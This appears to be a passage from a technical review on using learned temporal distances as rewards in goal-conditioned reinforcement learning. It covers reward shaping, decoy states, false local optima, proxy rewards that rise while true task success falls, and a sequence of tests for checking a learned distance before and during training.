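The theorem describes the best policy, which the agent still has to find. In the decoy example, the first step away from the decoy has a shaped reward of about −28, compared with about −1 for each step spent staying. Over the next 20 steps, the return is about −24 for leaving and −18 for staying. An agent that hasn't yet learned what happens after those 20 steps will stay.

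Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in two navigation tasks on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent saw only the squares around it and received a task reward for reaching the goal. They compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on the shortest path and one on the straight-line distance. In one task, the agent had to find the only gap in a line of lava. With a 7 × 7 view, the success rates were:

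| Potential | Average success over training | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 23% |
| Straight-line distance | 45% | 53% |
| Shortest path | 84% | 29% |

Shaping with the straight-line distance made no difference beyond the noise of ten runs per condition, although the theorem applies to it too. The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the gap. Its advantage over no shaping was barely significant here, but clearer when the agent had a 5 × 5 view.

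Shaping also increased early deaths. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0, and stepping into it gives the agent the shaping reward for all the remaining distance at once. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, that reward is 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards cancel out over the whole episode, but an agent that is just starting to learn has not yet learned to account for this.

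In the other task, the agent had to find a gap in an ordinary wall. With the 5 × 5 view, learning was less reliable with shaping, even though the distances were exact and the shaping formula was correct. All ten runs without shaping learned, while three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the part of the shaping reward that the agent receives even when standing still. They added a constant to the potentials to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

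*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid, potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly compared with ordinary hand-made bonuses. The main advantage of potential-based shaping was that the size of the shaping terms mattered less, so they needed less tuning.

### TLDR and what followed

Bae, Park and Lee (2024), in *TLDR*, built a system that pays for reductions in a learned distance. It learns without any task reward, in four steps:

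1. A network gives each state a position φ(*s*), and the distance between two states is the straight-line distance between their positions. Training uses the objective of Quasimetric RL, which limits the distance between consecutive states to one step.
2. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a goal that is far from the other states it has visited.
3. A goal-conditioned policy heads for this goal. Its reward for each step is

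$$r = \lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(g)\rVert - \lVert\varphi(s')-\varphi(g)\rVert.$$

4. In some episodes, a separate exploration policy then takes over and looks for states even further from those the agent already knows.

Bae and colleagues compared TLDR with METRA, which learns a set of skills that move the agent as far as possible in temporal distance, and PEG, which plans which goals to explore. In two mazes with an ant robot, only TLDR could reach a wide range of goals. It did less well with camera images. In a simulated kitchen, it moved all six objects at some point during training but rarely succeeded when asked to move a particular one.

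They also replaced only the reward for the goal-conditioned policy. TLDR's reward worked better than a reward of −1 per step until the goal is reached, and better than the negative of DDL's distance. This remained true when all the policies learned from the same million recorded steps, though these came from a trained TLDR agent. The comparison doesn't show that rewarding reductions in distance is better than using the negative distance as the reward, because TLDR and DDL also use different distances. TLDR estimates the length of the shortest path, whereas DDL measures how long the current policy takes. The −1 reward also used a discount factor of 0.99, while TLDR used 0.97.

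At γ = 0.97, TLDR's reward is equivalent to shaping plus 0.03 times the negative distance, so decoys can trap its agent. TLDR's learned distance can create these decoys because it is symmetric. For example, if the agent can drop off a ledge in one step, a goal at the top appears to be one step from the foot, even if the climb takes 30 steps. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric distance can make learning hard in such environments.

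Later systems have changed both the distance and how it is used. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from expert videos to estimate how far apart in time two frames are. It bases its reward on the shaping formula, including γ.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, use a quasimetric instead of a symmetric distance. Their method, DTRC, learns from recorded camera images and scores each recorded sequence of *k* actions by

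$$A = d(s_t,g) - d(s_{t+k},g) - k.$$

*A* is the undiscounted shaped step cost, summed over *k* steps. With an exact shortest-path distance and deterministic transitions, *A* is 0 if the recorded actions were optimal and negative otherwise. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher *A*.

The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't cover DTRC, however, because DTRC never sums the scores over a whole trajectory. If a recorded step enters the decoy from a state 31 steps from the goal, its score is 31 − 2 − 1 = 28, and the policy imitates it strongly. In this respect, DTRC is closer to a greedy choice that looks *k* steps ahead.

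Yuan and colleagues checked how often the learned distance fell after a recorded step, and compared the success rates of plain imitation and DTRC:

| Task | Steps on which the distance fell | Plain imitation | With temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 81% | 75% | 84% |
| TwoRoom | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Reacher | 59% | 68% | 100% |
| Cube | 72% | 91% | 97% |

Some recorded steps lead away from the goal, so these percentages shouldn't be 100%. The largest improvement came on Reacher, even though the distance fell on only 59% of steps there, so a noisy measure of progress can be useful. The improvement isn't due to the scores alone, because the policy also received the learned representation of the states as an input. On another task, PointMaze, full DTRC reached only 11% of goals, while a simpler imitation method reached 29%.

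### Choosing a reward

The choice of reward depends first on whether the agent can recognise the goal without the learned distance. A position sensor makes this possible, and so does hindsight relabelling, because the recording shows exactly when the agent reached the relabelled goal. In these cases, the safest choice is a reward of −1 per step, shaped by the learned distance, because errors in the distance can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This reward also suits a distance that ignores failures, provided that the agent keeps receiving −1 per step after a failure or receives an equivalent penalty. Training some agents without shaping is still a useful comparison, given the runs that got stuck in loops.

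If the only information about the goal is a camera image, the distance may have to define the task. The negative distance and the distance reduction then have the same best policies, so the choice between them depends on practical concerns. At 500 steps from the goal, a step in the right direction changes the negative distance from −500 to −499, which is hard for a network to distinguish. The distance reduction is 1 for the same step, but it can be very noisy because it is the difference between two estimates. If each estimate has an independent error of 2 steps, the difference has an error of about 2.8. With either reward, a discount factor close to 1 makes decoys less dangerous.

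A threshold makes sense when the learned distance is reliable near the goal but unreliable farther away, as with step-count regression on short recordings. The agent then needs another source of guidance until it gets near the goal.

Choosing actions greedily by distance is suitable only if the distance already accounts for failure and is accurate enough to rank neighbouring states. Greedy choice failed in the experiments with DDL and ChronoSRL, which both learned their distances only from successful arrivals.

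## How a wrong distance misleads the agent

When a learned distance misleads an agent, the reward often rises even though the agent isn't getting closer to what its designers wanted. The cause can be a moving threshold, an estimation error, a goal the agent can imitate without reaching, or an objective that leaves something out. Researchers have observed some of these failures in experiments and only inferred others from how the methods work.

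### A success threshold that grows with the agent's skill

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues give their agent a reward of 1 and end the episode once the learned distance to the goal falls below a threshold ε. They call the region within this threshold the ε-sphere. They fit the distance to the agent's own trajectories, so it measures how many steps the current policy takes to reach the goal. As the policy gets faster, more states come within ε steps of the goal, and the sphere expands.

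Suppose an attempt counts as a success when the learned distance to the goal is at most 5 steps. If a clumsy robot covers half a metre per step, it succeeds anywhere within 2.5 metres of the goal. Once it covers a metre per step, it succeeds anywhere within 5 metres, which on an open floor is four times the area. The learned distance is still correct for the current policy, but the test of success has become easier.

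The agent learns the shortest path to the edge of the region around the goal, where the episode ends, and gets no practice at reaching the goal from inside. The region grows until the policy can't get any faster, so a success rate measured by the learned distance would rise partly because the test gets easier.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues showed the growth with an ant robot in a U-shaped maze, where the goals were positions. At several stages of training, they mapped the learned distance of a reference state near the start from all other states. The area of short distances grew as the policy improved. The maps don't show that this harmed the agent. The inflated success rate is an inference, because the study measured success by straight-line distance with a fixed radius. The effect did not appear when the goals were full states of the robot, possibly because the researchers stabilised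 the ant during evaluation.

Their remedy is to let the agent move at random for a fixed number of steps after each episode and fit the distance only to those steps. A random policy never improves, so the threshold keeps roughly the same meaning. In the maze, this made the area of short distances grow much less. By the straight-line measure, however, agents trained with either distance did about equally well.

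Random movement takes extra robot time and covers little ground. In the earlier corridor example, a random walker needed 100 steps on average to get 10 squares away, so short random walks measure distances only to nearby states. That is enough for a threshold, but not for a reward that must guide the agent from far away. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also suggest lowering ε for each goal as the agent gets better at reaching it, but they leave this to future work.

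### Places that falsely look close to the goal

An estimation error can also keep an agent in the wrong place, as the decoy did in the previous section. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) studies this problem in agents that first explore without a task. The simulated agent seeks out situations where the predictions of several learned models differ. It records 200,000 steps, which would take a real robot about two hours. The researchers then train a goal-conditioned value function on these recordings, without further practice. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, so a higher value corresponds to a shorter distance.

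Many failures have been traced to *T-local optima*. A T-local optimum is a state that looks closer to the goal than any other state the agent can reach from it in one step, although some state more than one step away looks closer still. These optima arise only from estimation errors. With exact distances, the value of a state is γ times the average value of the states that the best action can lead to. At least one of those states has a value no lower than that average, and therefore higher than the current state's.

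The *depth* of an optimum is the largest number of steps within which no other state looks closer to the goal. The decoy in the previous section has a depth of 28, because the nearest state that looks closer is 29 steps away.

In a large maze, the learned values had a false peak in a corner, where a greedy agent got trapped. Bagatella and Martius trained 30 value functions per task and counted the false peaks among states along the resulting trajectories. Successful attempts generally contained fewer false peaks. This pattern was clearest in the maze and weaker in a pushing task that needs only short-term planning. The counts are noisy because they rely on sampled states.

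Too little data probably contributes to these errors. Success rates were lower with 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps than with 200,000, but this comparison doesn't show whether the smaller datasets produced more optima.

The first remedy is to look further ahead. A planner replaces the trained policy network, which considers only the next state. The planner simulates many action sequences in a learned model, picks the one whose final state has the highest value, carries out the first action and plans again. With a horizon of 15 steps, it can escape shallow optima but not one with a depth of 28.

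For deeper optima, Bagatella and Martius build a graph from up to 1,000 recorded states. They remove as many of the long links as they can while keeping the agent connected to the goal. The distance to the goal is then the sum of the short distances along the best remaining path, and the planner uses this sum instead of the original long-range estimate. The success rates were:

| Method | Large maze | Pressing buttons in order | Pushing an object | Kitchen |
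|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 14.4% | 26.7% | 8.3% | 11.0% |
| Planning with learned values | 30.1% | 23.2% | 69.3% | 37.9% |
| Planning with values from the graph | 70.5% | 41.0% | 64.7% | 36.5% |
| Planning without learned values | 3% | 10% | 73% | 43% |

The method in the last row rewards the agent only for being within a set radius of the goal. It did at least as well as the other methods on the pushing and kitchen tasks, so a good planner hardly needed a learned distance there. In the maze and button tasks, the goal was too far away for the planner to find without a learned distance, and correcting the long-range estimates helped a lot.

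The graph doesn't remove the error from the value function, and a falsely short link can survive the pruning. Planning with the graph is also slow, taking about three seconds per action, while the planner alone could choose 3 actions per second and the policy network more than 100. Bagatella and Martius tried to correct the value function itself by penalising high values at the optima, but this was sensitive to the settings and often made the estimates too low.

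Later work also found short distances more trustworthy than long ones. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plans over distances converted from the value functions of existing agents. With a reward of −1 per step, the conversion is

$$\hat d(s,g) = \frac{\log\big(1+(1-\gamma)V(s,g)\big)}{\log\gamma},$$

so a value of −26 with γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 30 steps. The study found these estimates reliable for nearby states.

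*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) measured how quickly this reliability fades for distances between world models' internal representations. In a medium-sized maze, the rank correlation between these distances and the true number of steps was 0.82 within 5 blocks but only 0.27 within 30. With two rooms joined by a doorway at the bottom, every model tested represented much of the wrong room as close to the goal.

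The success rate alone doesn't distinguish such a trap from a goal that is hard to reach. An observer also has to see where the failed attempts end. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), success fell as goals got further away, but the agent could behave very differently for goals at similar distances. For some goals, it succeeded from most starting points, while for others, states elsewhere also attracted it.

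A different representation can remove some of these errors. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces* (2024) compared value functions learned from random movement in a branching maze. Only its own method, MetricRL, correctly gave a low value to a corner in a different branch from the goal. MetricRL is designed to preserve the order of distances rather than the exact number of steps, and an agent needs that order to choose between neighbouring states.

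### Copying the appearance of the goal

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to carry out tasks described in text or shown in a short video. A video-language model turns the text or video into a list of numbers, and a second network maps these to a goal state in a learned world model. The policy then practises reaching this state inside the world model. Everything is learned from recordings without rewards.

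The researchers tried two rewards. One was the cosine similarity between the internal representations of the current state and the goal state, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. The other was the negative of a temporal distance they learned from step counts in the recordings. As in LEXA, they labelled pairs of states from different trajectories with the maximum distance.

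On the running task, the agent with the similarity reward did well at first. As training continued, the similarity reward kept rising while the true return fell almost to its lowest level. The final policy made running movements on the spot or crept forward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged the agent to match the appearance of a single goal state and ignore the movement over several steps that running requires.

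The training reward rose steadily and gave no sign of the failure. The researchers noticed it because the simulator also provided the true reward, which the agent never received. With the temporal distance, the learned and true rewards rose together. Over seven locomotion tasks, the average rank correlation between learned and true returns was 0.54 for the temporal distance and −0.02 for similarity.

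The temporal distance probably helped because a state in the world model includes information about earlier movement. A robot standing still in a running pose looks like a running robot but needs several steps to get up to speed. The study didn't test this explanation separately.

Wang and colleagues also added a temporal distance to GenRL, an earlier method that matches a sequence of states instead of a single goal state. On their scale, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 that of an expert. Averaging their results by type of task gives:

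| Tasks | FOUNDER, similarity | FOUNDER, temporal distance | GenRL, similarity | GenRL, temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (4 tasks) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Walking and running (7) | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Flips (3) | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Kitchen (5) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

FOUNDER's two versions differ only in the reward, and the one with the temporal distance did far better on tasks that involve movement. This is good evidence that a temporal distance can prevent an agent from merely copying the look of a goal. But the temporal distance made GenRL worse at walking and running, so the benefit depends on how the rest of the system represents the goal.

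The temporal distance is still a proxy. On the task of turning on a burner, FOUNDER succeeded every time with a similarity reward but only 60% of the time with the temporal distance. When used to sort trajectories into good and bad, the temporal-distance reward marked no bad trajectories as good, but it missed about half of the good ones. Wang and colleagues consider missing good behaviour the less harmful mistake, because rewarding bad behaviour teaches the agent to repeat it. The method also can't represent parts of a task that never appear in the recordings.

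### When practice corrects the reward

If an agent collects its own data, the learned reward affects where it goes, and the data it collects there change the reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) studies this feedback in an agent that always pursues the same distant goal. The agent trains a network with contrastive learning, and its policy picks actions that the network scores as likely to lead to the goal.

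Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how well the network fits its data, this policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\Big],$$

where ψ is the learned representation of a state. The similarity between the current state and the goal therefore acts as a reward, although nobody designed it as one. It isn't a step count, but the network is trained to predict which states the agent will reach.

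At the start of training, almost every state has a representation similar to the goal's, so the environment is full of decoys. The agent removes them by visiting them:

1. It goes to the states that look most like the goal.
2. If the goal isn't there, training makes the representations of those states less similar to the goal's.
3. States that the agent has not visited now look more attractive, so it goes there next.
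4. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent learns to repeat the path.

Before the agent first solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the states it visited most often looked less like the goal than other states did; afterwards, they looked more like it. The correction also works without a neural network, as long as each state is represented by a list of numbers. An agent that instead stored a separate similarity score for each pair of states needed about 100 times as much data.

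They then prevented the correction by fixing the representation of one patch in a four-room maze so that it always matched the goal's. The agent visited the patch's room far more often than in a normal run, and it often detoured through the patch even when it reached the real goal. This shows that a persistent error in the learned reward can draw an agent away from its goal.

The agent also has to collect the right data. When it practised with goals chosen uniformly from the whole maze, the states it visited often kept their similarity to the original goal, and it explored poorly. An observer can look for this problem in the agent's visits, because a decoy keeps attracting the agent until practice corrects it.

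Some other methods of learning a distance don't correct it after an unsuccessful visit. Suppose the agent waits at the decoy, which has an estimated distance of 2 steps from the goal but a true distance of 30. With undiscounted one-step bootstrapping in a table, each update sets the decoy's distance to one more than the smallest current estimate among the decoy and its neighbours, so the estimate rises by one each time and reaches 30 after 28 updates. Step-count regression can't correct the estimate from this visit, because the agent never gets from the decoy to the goal and so records no step count for that pair. Using censored attempts, or labelling unconnected pairs as distant, would supply some evidence. This comparison follows from the update rules, not from an experiment.

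### When the data cannot change

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't check a decoy by visiting it. Even a dataset that contains the relevant transitions can mislead the agent if the method learns mainly from those that turned out well by chance.

In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call this problem a *path mirage*. They studied mazes in which entering a teleporter sends the agent to one of three exits with equal probability. Some exits can lead to a dead end from which the agent can't reach the goal. A planner using ordinary learned distances repeatedly sent the agent into the teleporters, and only about 33% of attempts succeeded.

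An agent's success rate can rise because of lucky random events, even if the agent hasn't learned to cope with randomness. When trained on a dataset of short recordings, HIQL, a widely used hierarchical method, failed even in a maze without teleporters. With teleporters, it succeeded about 33% of the time because random jumps sometimes carried it towards the goal.

The proposed remedy, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), works in four steps:

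1. A sequence model learns to predict the next five actions and states in the recordings.
2. BGP groups the states where these predictions are most uncertain and uses one state from each group as a landmark.
3. For each possible link to a landmark, BGP looks at all the places that recordings go from there. The link costs more if those places are further from the goal, and BGP removes it if one of them has no route to the goal.
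4. The agent follows the cheapest path through the remaining landmarks.

On three teleporter datasets with an ant robot, BGP reached 90% to 93% of goals, while HIQL reached 34% to 42%. BGP's link weights mattered most. Replacing them with the ordinary learned distance reduced its average on two of these datasets from 91% to 44%, while choosing landmarks at random reduced it to 69%.

BGP can only avoid failures that appear in the recordings. Its cost formula also has the same weakness as expected arrival time, because any chance of a dead end makes the average infinite. In practice, BGP estimates the average from samples, so it may miss a very rare failure.

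### An exact distance with the wrong objective

Estimating a distance more accurately doesn't help if the distance leaves out something people care about. For example, the success-only distance favours the risky route, and the first arrival time didn't reward the humanoid for staying upright at its goal. An observer who records only arrivals would count those runs as successes even though the humanoid fell.

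A goal may not specify how the agent should move. When Bohlinger and Peters trained a four-legged robot to move at a commanded velocity, agents that used two contrastive methods learned to fall in the commanded direction, and their episodes ended within about 40 steps. A falling robot briefly moves in that direction, so a measure that ignores falls could count this as progress.

Bohlinger and Peters let designers add such requirements to the distance as extra time. If the agent takes τ steps to reach the goal and step *t* has a cost *c*<sub>t</sub>, the training target becomes

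$$\tilde\tau = \tau + \lambda\sum_{t<\tau} c_t,$$

where λ sets how much the costs matter. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps, 6 of them on a slippery ramp, or take a dry route of 14 steps. If each step on the ramp has a cost of 1, the ramp route counts as 10 + 6λ steps. With λ = 0.5 it counts as 13, and the robot still takes the ramp. With λ = 1 it counts as 16, so the robot takes the dry route.

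The designer has to choose the costs and λ, and anticipate what might go wrong. The sum also covers only the steps before arrival, so this change alone doesn't discourage a fall afterwards.

The walking experiments show how hard this choice can be, because a cost that improves one behaviour can prevent another, even when the agent learns both with the same method. The cost that stopped the robot from walking backwards also kept it from climbing more than a few centimetres when the task was to climb a box. When Bohlinger and Peters removed the cost for that task, the robot climbed the boxes backwards.

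To keep their agent out of one room, Bastankhah and colleagues set the learned representation of every state in that room to the opposite of the goal's. The agent avoided the room during both training and testing, and found other routes to the goal. With this method, people can forbid an area without designing a reward, but they still have to mark the area.

A goal can also include details that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the goal is a photograph of a kettle on the stove, taken when a cupboard door happened to be open. If moving the kettle takes 40 steps and opening the door takes 10, the exact distance to the goal is 50 steps. An agent that only opens the door has covered a fifth of that distance without starting the intended task. If the photograph also shows a shadow that has since moved, the exact scene may be unreachable, which would make the distance infinite from every state.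 These examples are inferences from the definition of the distance.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues found experimental evidence that extra details make goals harder to learn. They trained a simulated ball to reach either a position or a position with a specified velocity, and it learned more slowly when the goal included velocity. An ant robot's full state has 41 numbers, so they replaced its goals with stable poses to make learning feasible.

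The usual remedy is to include only the relevant features in the goal, but this can remove useful guidance. For the robot-arm tasks on which ChronoSRL failed, Bohlinger and Peters suggest adding the gripper's position to a goal that contained only the object's position, so that moving towards the object would count as progress. Someone would then also have to choose the gripper's final position.

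## Testing a learned distance before and during training

Training a policy on a wrong distance can waste days of robot time, and the policy's failure may not reveal what was wrong, so it is quicker to test the distance first. A sensible order is to compare the distance with recorded arrivals, retrain it several times, check its structure, and look for states that it wrongly places near the goal. Policy training comes last, with success measured independently of the distance.

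### Test 1: Compare predictions with held-out arrivals

The most direct test uses attempts that the network has never seen:

1. Before training, set aside whole attempts. Setting aside individual pairs of states isn't enough, because all the pairs from one attempt share its detours.
2. Group the attempts by predicted distance, for example 1 to 10 steps, 11 to 50 and 51 to 200. Grouping them by observed arrival time would leave out the attempts that never arrived.
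3. For each attempt, write down the step of the first arrival. If the agent didn't arrive, write down how long the attempt lasted.
4. Compare predictions with outcomes separately in each group.

Suppose the network predicts 10 steps from a start state to a goal. Of ten attempts, four arrive after 5, 10, 10 and 15 steps, and six have not arrived when the recording stops after 20. Counting each of those six as 20 steps gives a mean of 16, and the true expected arrival time is at least that long. The prediction looks perfect if it is compared only with the successful attempts, which take 10 steps on average.

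The survival curve gives the share of attempts still on their way after each step:

| Steps taken | Attempts that have not arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | ██████████ | 1.0 |
| 5 to 9 | █████████ | 0.9 |
| 10 to 14 | ███████ | 0.7 |
| 15 to 20 | ██████ | 0.6 |

The area under the curve over the first 20 steps is 5 × (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 16, which equals the capped mean. The curve also shows that most attempts fail, which the mean of the successes does not show.

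An attempt that ends early for an unrelated reason counts only up to the step where it ends. If the battery had run out at step 8 in one of the six failed attempts, eight attempts would remain at step 10. Two of those eight reach the goal at step 10, so the curve would fall to 0.9 × 6/8 = 0.675 there instead of 0.7. An attempt in which the robot falls over stays in the count, because it has failed.

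Whether a prediction of 10 is correct depends on the definition of the distance:

| Definition | What the ten attempts imply |
|---|---|
| Average over successful attempts | 10 steps, for arrivals within the first 20 |
| Expected arrival time | At least 16 steps, with no upper limit |
| Discounted distance, γ = 0.9 | Between 14.6 and 18.0 steps |

The limits in the last row come from two extreme assumptions about the six failed attempts. If they would never have arrived, the average of γ^*T* is 0.149, which corresponds to 18.0 steps. If they would all have arrived at step 21, the average is 0.215, or 14.6 steps. Discounting gives little weight to arrivals after the recording ends, so even short recordings can test this distance fairly precisely.

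The attempts also have to come from the policy that the distance describes. Myers and colleagues stress that this may be either the policy that collected the data or the best possible one. Bohlinger and Peters attribute the 11% to 16% error in their predicted waiting times to a mismatch between the policy that collected the training data, which acted partly at random, and the policy in the test, which did not.

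A learned distance for the best policy is harder to test. In a deterministic environment, reaching the goal in 12 steps proves that the shortest path is at most 12 steps, so a prediction of 20 is wrong. But attempts that take more than 5 steps can't disprove a prediction of 5, because they may all have missed a shorter path. In a simulated maze, a search over the map can find the exact distance.

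A learned distance can also score well overall just by tracking straight-line distance. To test their distance across a whole maze, Bohlinger and Peters started the ant robot four times from every free cell of Ant Hardest Maze. The learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the remaining steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because straight-line distance also follows the number of steps closely in that maze. They therefore repeated the test in Ant U4-Maze, where the goal lies behind a wall, and controlled statistically for straight-line distance. The remaining correlation was 0.62, so the network had learned more than straight-line distance. Both tests used only attempts that reached the goal, so they can't show whether the distance accounts for failures.

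The separate groups matter because a distance can be excellent at short range and useless at long range. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* created this situation by adding noise to only the longest quarter of exact maze distances. The rank correlation with the true distances stayed at 0.997 for nearby goals and fell from 1 to −0.41 for the most distant ones.

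Each group needs enough attempts to estimate its success rate precisely. For a success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten attempts and about 5 with 100. Even a large test can't detect errors at states that no held-out attempt visited.

If the distance has to work on new tasks, whole tasks should be held out of training too. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to predict how many seconds a robot needs to finish a task, and measured the average error on tasks absent from training. Adding training tasks kept reducing this error, but adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping.

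### Test 2: Retrain the network several times

A single network can't show whether its error is bias or variance. Suppose the true distance between two states is 40 steps, and we train five networks with each of two methods. The numbers are invented:

| Method | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 22, 25, 24, 21, 23 | 23 | 1.6 | −17 |
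| Step-count regression | 31, 58, 44, 27, 50 | 42 | 12.9 | +2 |

Choosing networks by how well they agree would favor the bootstrapped ones, which are less accurate. A typical bootstrapped network is off by about 17 steps, compared with about 12 for a typical regression network. Averaging the five networks of each kind leaves the bootstrapped error at about 17 steps but lowers the regression error to about 2, because averaging reduces scatter but can't remove an error that all the networks share.

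With only five networks, the mean of the regression networks has a standard error of 5.8 steps, so its error of +2 steps could easily be chance. The mean of the bootstrapped networks has a standard error of only 0.7 steps, so its error of −17 steps is clearly bias.

Retraining is enough to measure the spread, but calculating the bias also requires the true distance or, if that isn't available, the held-out arrivals from Test 1. A low TD error can't replace either one, because Park and colleagues found similar TD errors in networks with very different value errors.

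Retraining on the same data from new random weights measures only the variation caused by randomness in training. To include variation caused by the data, researchers can collect new datasets or resample whole attempts from the old one. If networks trained on the same dataset learn similar distances but networks trained on different datasets don't, more data should help. More data may not solve the problem if the distances differ even between networks trained on the same dataset.

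The spread between networks' distance estimates should be measured at several distances, because networks that give similar estimates for goals 5 steps away may still differ for goals 200 steps away. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, success rates varied more between training runs when the goal was further away.

### Test 3: Check the structure

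Three checks need no new attempts:

- The distance from a state to itself should be zero.
- Where one direction is clearly harder, as at a ledge, the distance should be longer in that direction.
- For many sets of three states, the *slack* should not be negative:

$$\Delta = d(s,w) + d(w,g) - d(s,g).$$

Negative slack means that the learned distance violates the triangle inequality. This indicates an estimation error only if the true distance satisfies the inequality, and some distances, such as the success-only average, do not always satisfy it.

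Distances can pass all three checks without being accurate. For example, distances that are all twice their true values would pass. With a quasimetric network, the third check can't fail. Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, use slack to recognise subgoals that would require a detour, and point out that slack is non-negative in their network even before training.

A waypoint that every route must pass through allows a stricter test, because the slack there should be exactly zero. Suppose a doorway is the only connection between two rooms, and the network predicts 10 steps from the start to the doorway, 15 from the doorway to the goal, and 12 for the whole trip. The triangle inequality holds, since 12 is less than 25, but at least one of the three distances must be wrong. If Test 1 has confirmed the two short distances, the network has learned a false shortcut through the wall.

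When states have a position, a map of the learned distances to one goal can quickly reveal errors. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* shows such maps for a large ant maze with exploratory recordings. GCIQL, a bootstrapped method, gave short distances only in a small region around the goal. The maps for contrastive learning and Quasimetric RL contained many irregular patches. In *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), all three methods reached 0% of the goals with the same dataset. The maps cover only a few goals, however, and are hard to draw for a robot arm with several objects.

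Researchers can test a model that takes video as input by playing a recording backwards, which should make the predicted progress fall. Wu and colleagues tested TOPReward this way. It derives progress from a vision-language model's probability that the task is complete. On LIBERO, one version scored 0.76 on recordings played forwards but −0.34 on those played backwards, so its predictions tended to rise in both cases.

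Huang and colleagues found one way such errors can arise. They normally shuffle the video frames during training. When they stopped shuffling, the model's score for ranking attempts by quality fell from 0.70 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They attribute the drop to the model inferring progress from a frame's place in the sequence instead of its content.

### Test 4: Look for states that falsely appear near

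Random test pairs can easily miss the most damaging errors. Suppose a maze has 1,000 recorded states and the network wrongly places one of them within 5 steps of the goal. A random sample of 100 states has only a 10% chance of including that state, but an agent that maximises the reward will tend to seek out such states.

The remedy is to search where the agent would search:

1. Pick a goal and compute the predicted distance to it from every recorded state.
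2. Select the states with the shortest predictions. In the example, only 21 states have a prediction of 5 steps or less, so it is practical to test them all.
3. Start the agent in each of these states several times and let it try to reach the goal. Allow much more time than predicted, for example 50 steps for a prediction of 5.
4. Record first arrivals and failures as in Test 1, and repeat the search for other goals.

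A simulator can place the agent in any state, but on a real robot a person may have to set up the scene. It therefore makes sense to start with cases where the learned distance seems likely to be wrong, such as states on the other side of a wall or a peg stuck beside its socket.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that the distance is wrong, because the policy may be too poor to reach even a nearby goal. If a second controller, a planner or a person steering the robot gets from the state to the goal in about 5 steps, the distance is plausible as a shortest path and the failure comes from the policy. The search also can't find decoys among unrecorded states. A policy may reach such states during training, so the search has to be repeated with the new data.

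### Test 5: Train a policy and watch an independent measure

A distance can pass all four tests and still be a poor reward, for example because it leaves out something that matters. The last test is therefore to train a policy and plot the learned reward alongside a measure of success that the agent never receives. If the reward rises while the measure stays flat or falls, the reward is misleading. Wang and colleagues noticed the running agent's failure this way.

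In simulation, the measure can come from the simulator, which has the exact position of every object. On a real robot, it can come from a sensor that the reward doesn't use, such as an angle sensor on a valve or a switch behind a drawer. If neither is available, a few human labels are enough to start with. From 200 attempts, a person could judge 20 at random and the 20 with the highest learned reward. The random attempts give a rough success rate, and the high-reward attempts show what the reward encourages. The person shouldn't see the rewards while judging.

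The independent measure has to cover what people want from the controller, not just whether it reaches the goal. When Bohlinger and Peters removed the part of ChronoSRL that predicts time near the goal, the simulated humanoid still reached its goal in 98% of test episodes, but it lost 426 of 1,000 steps after falls, compared with 106 for the full method.

It is also useful to compare trained agents with one that does nothing. In the velocity task, a four-legged robot that added no actions of its own to a preset gait fell after 54 steps. The contrastive agents that had learned to fall in the commanded direction lasted only 32 to 41 steps, so by this measure they did worse than no policy.

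If the policy fails, replacing the learned distance with an exact one shows whether the distance caused the failure. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* made a similar replacement in simulated mazes, but used the distances to describe the goal to the policy, not as a reward. Over five tasks with one learning method, average success was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned ones, so the learned distances were not what limited success. In a large ant maze, a different encoding of the agent's own position raised success from 32% to 84%.

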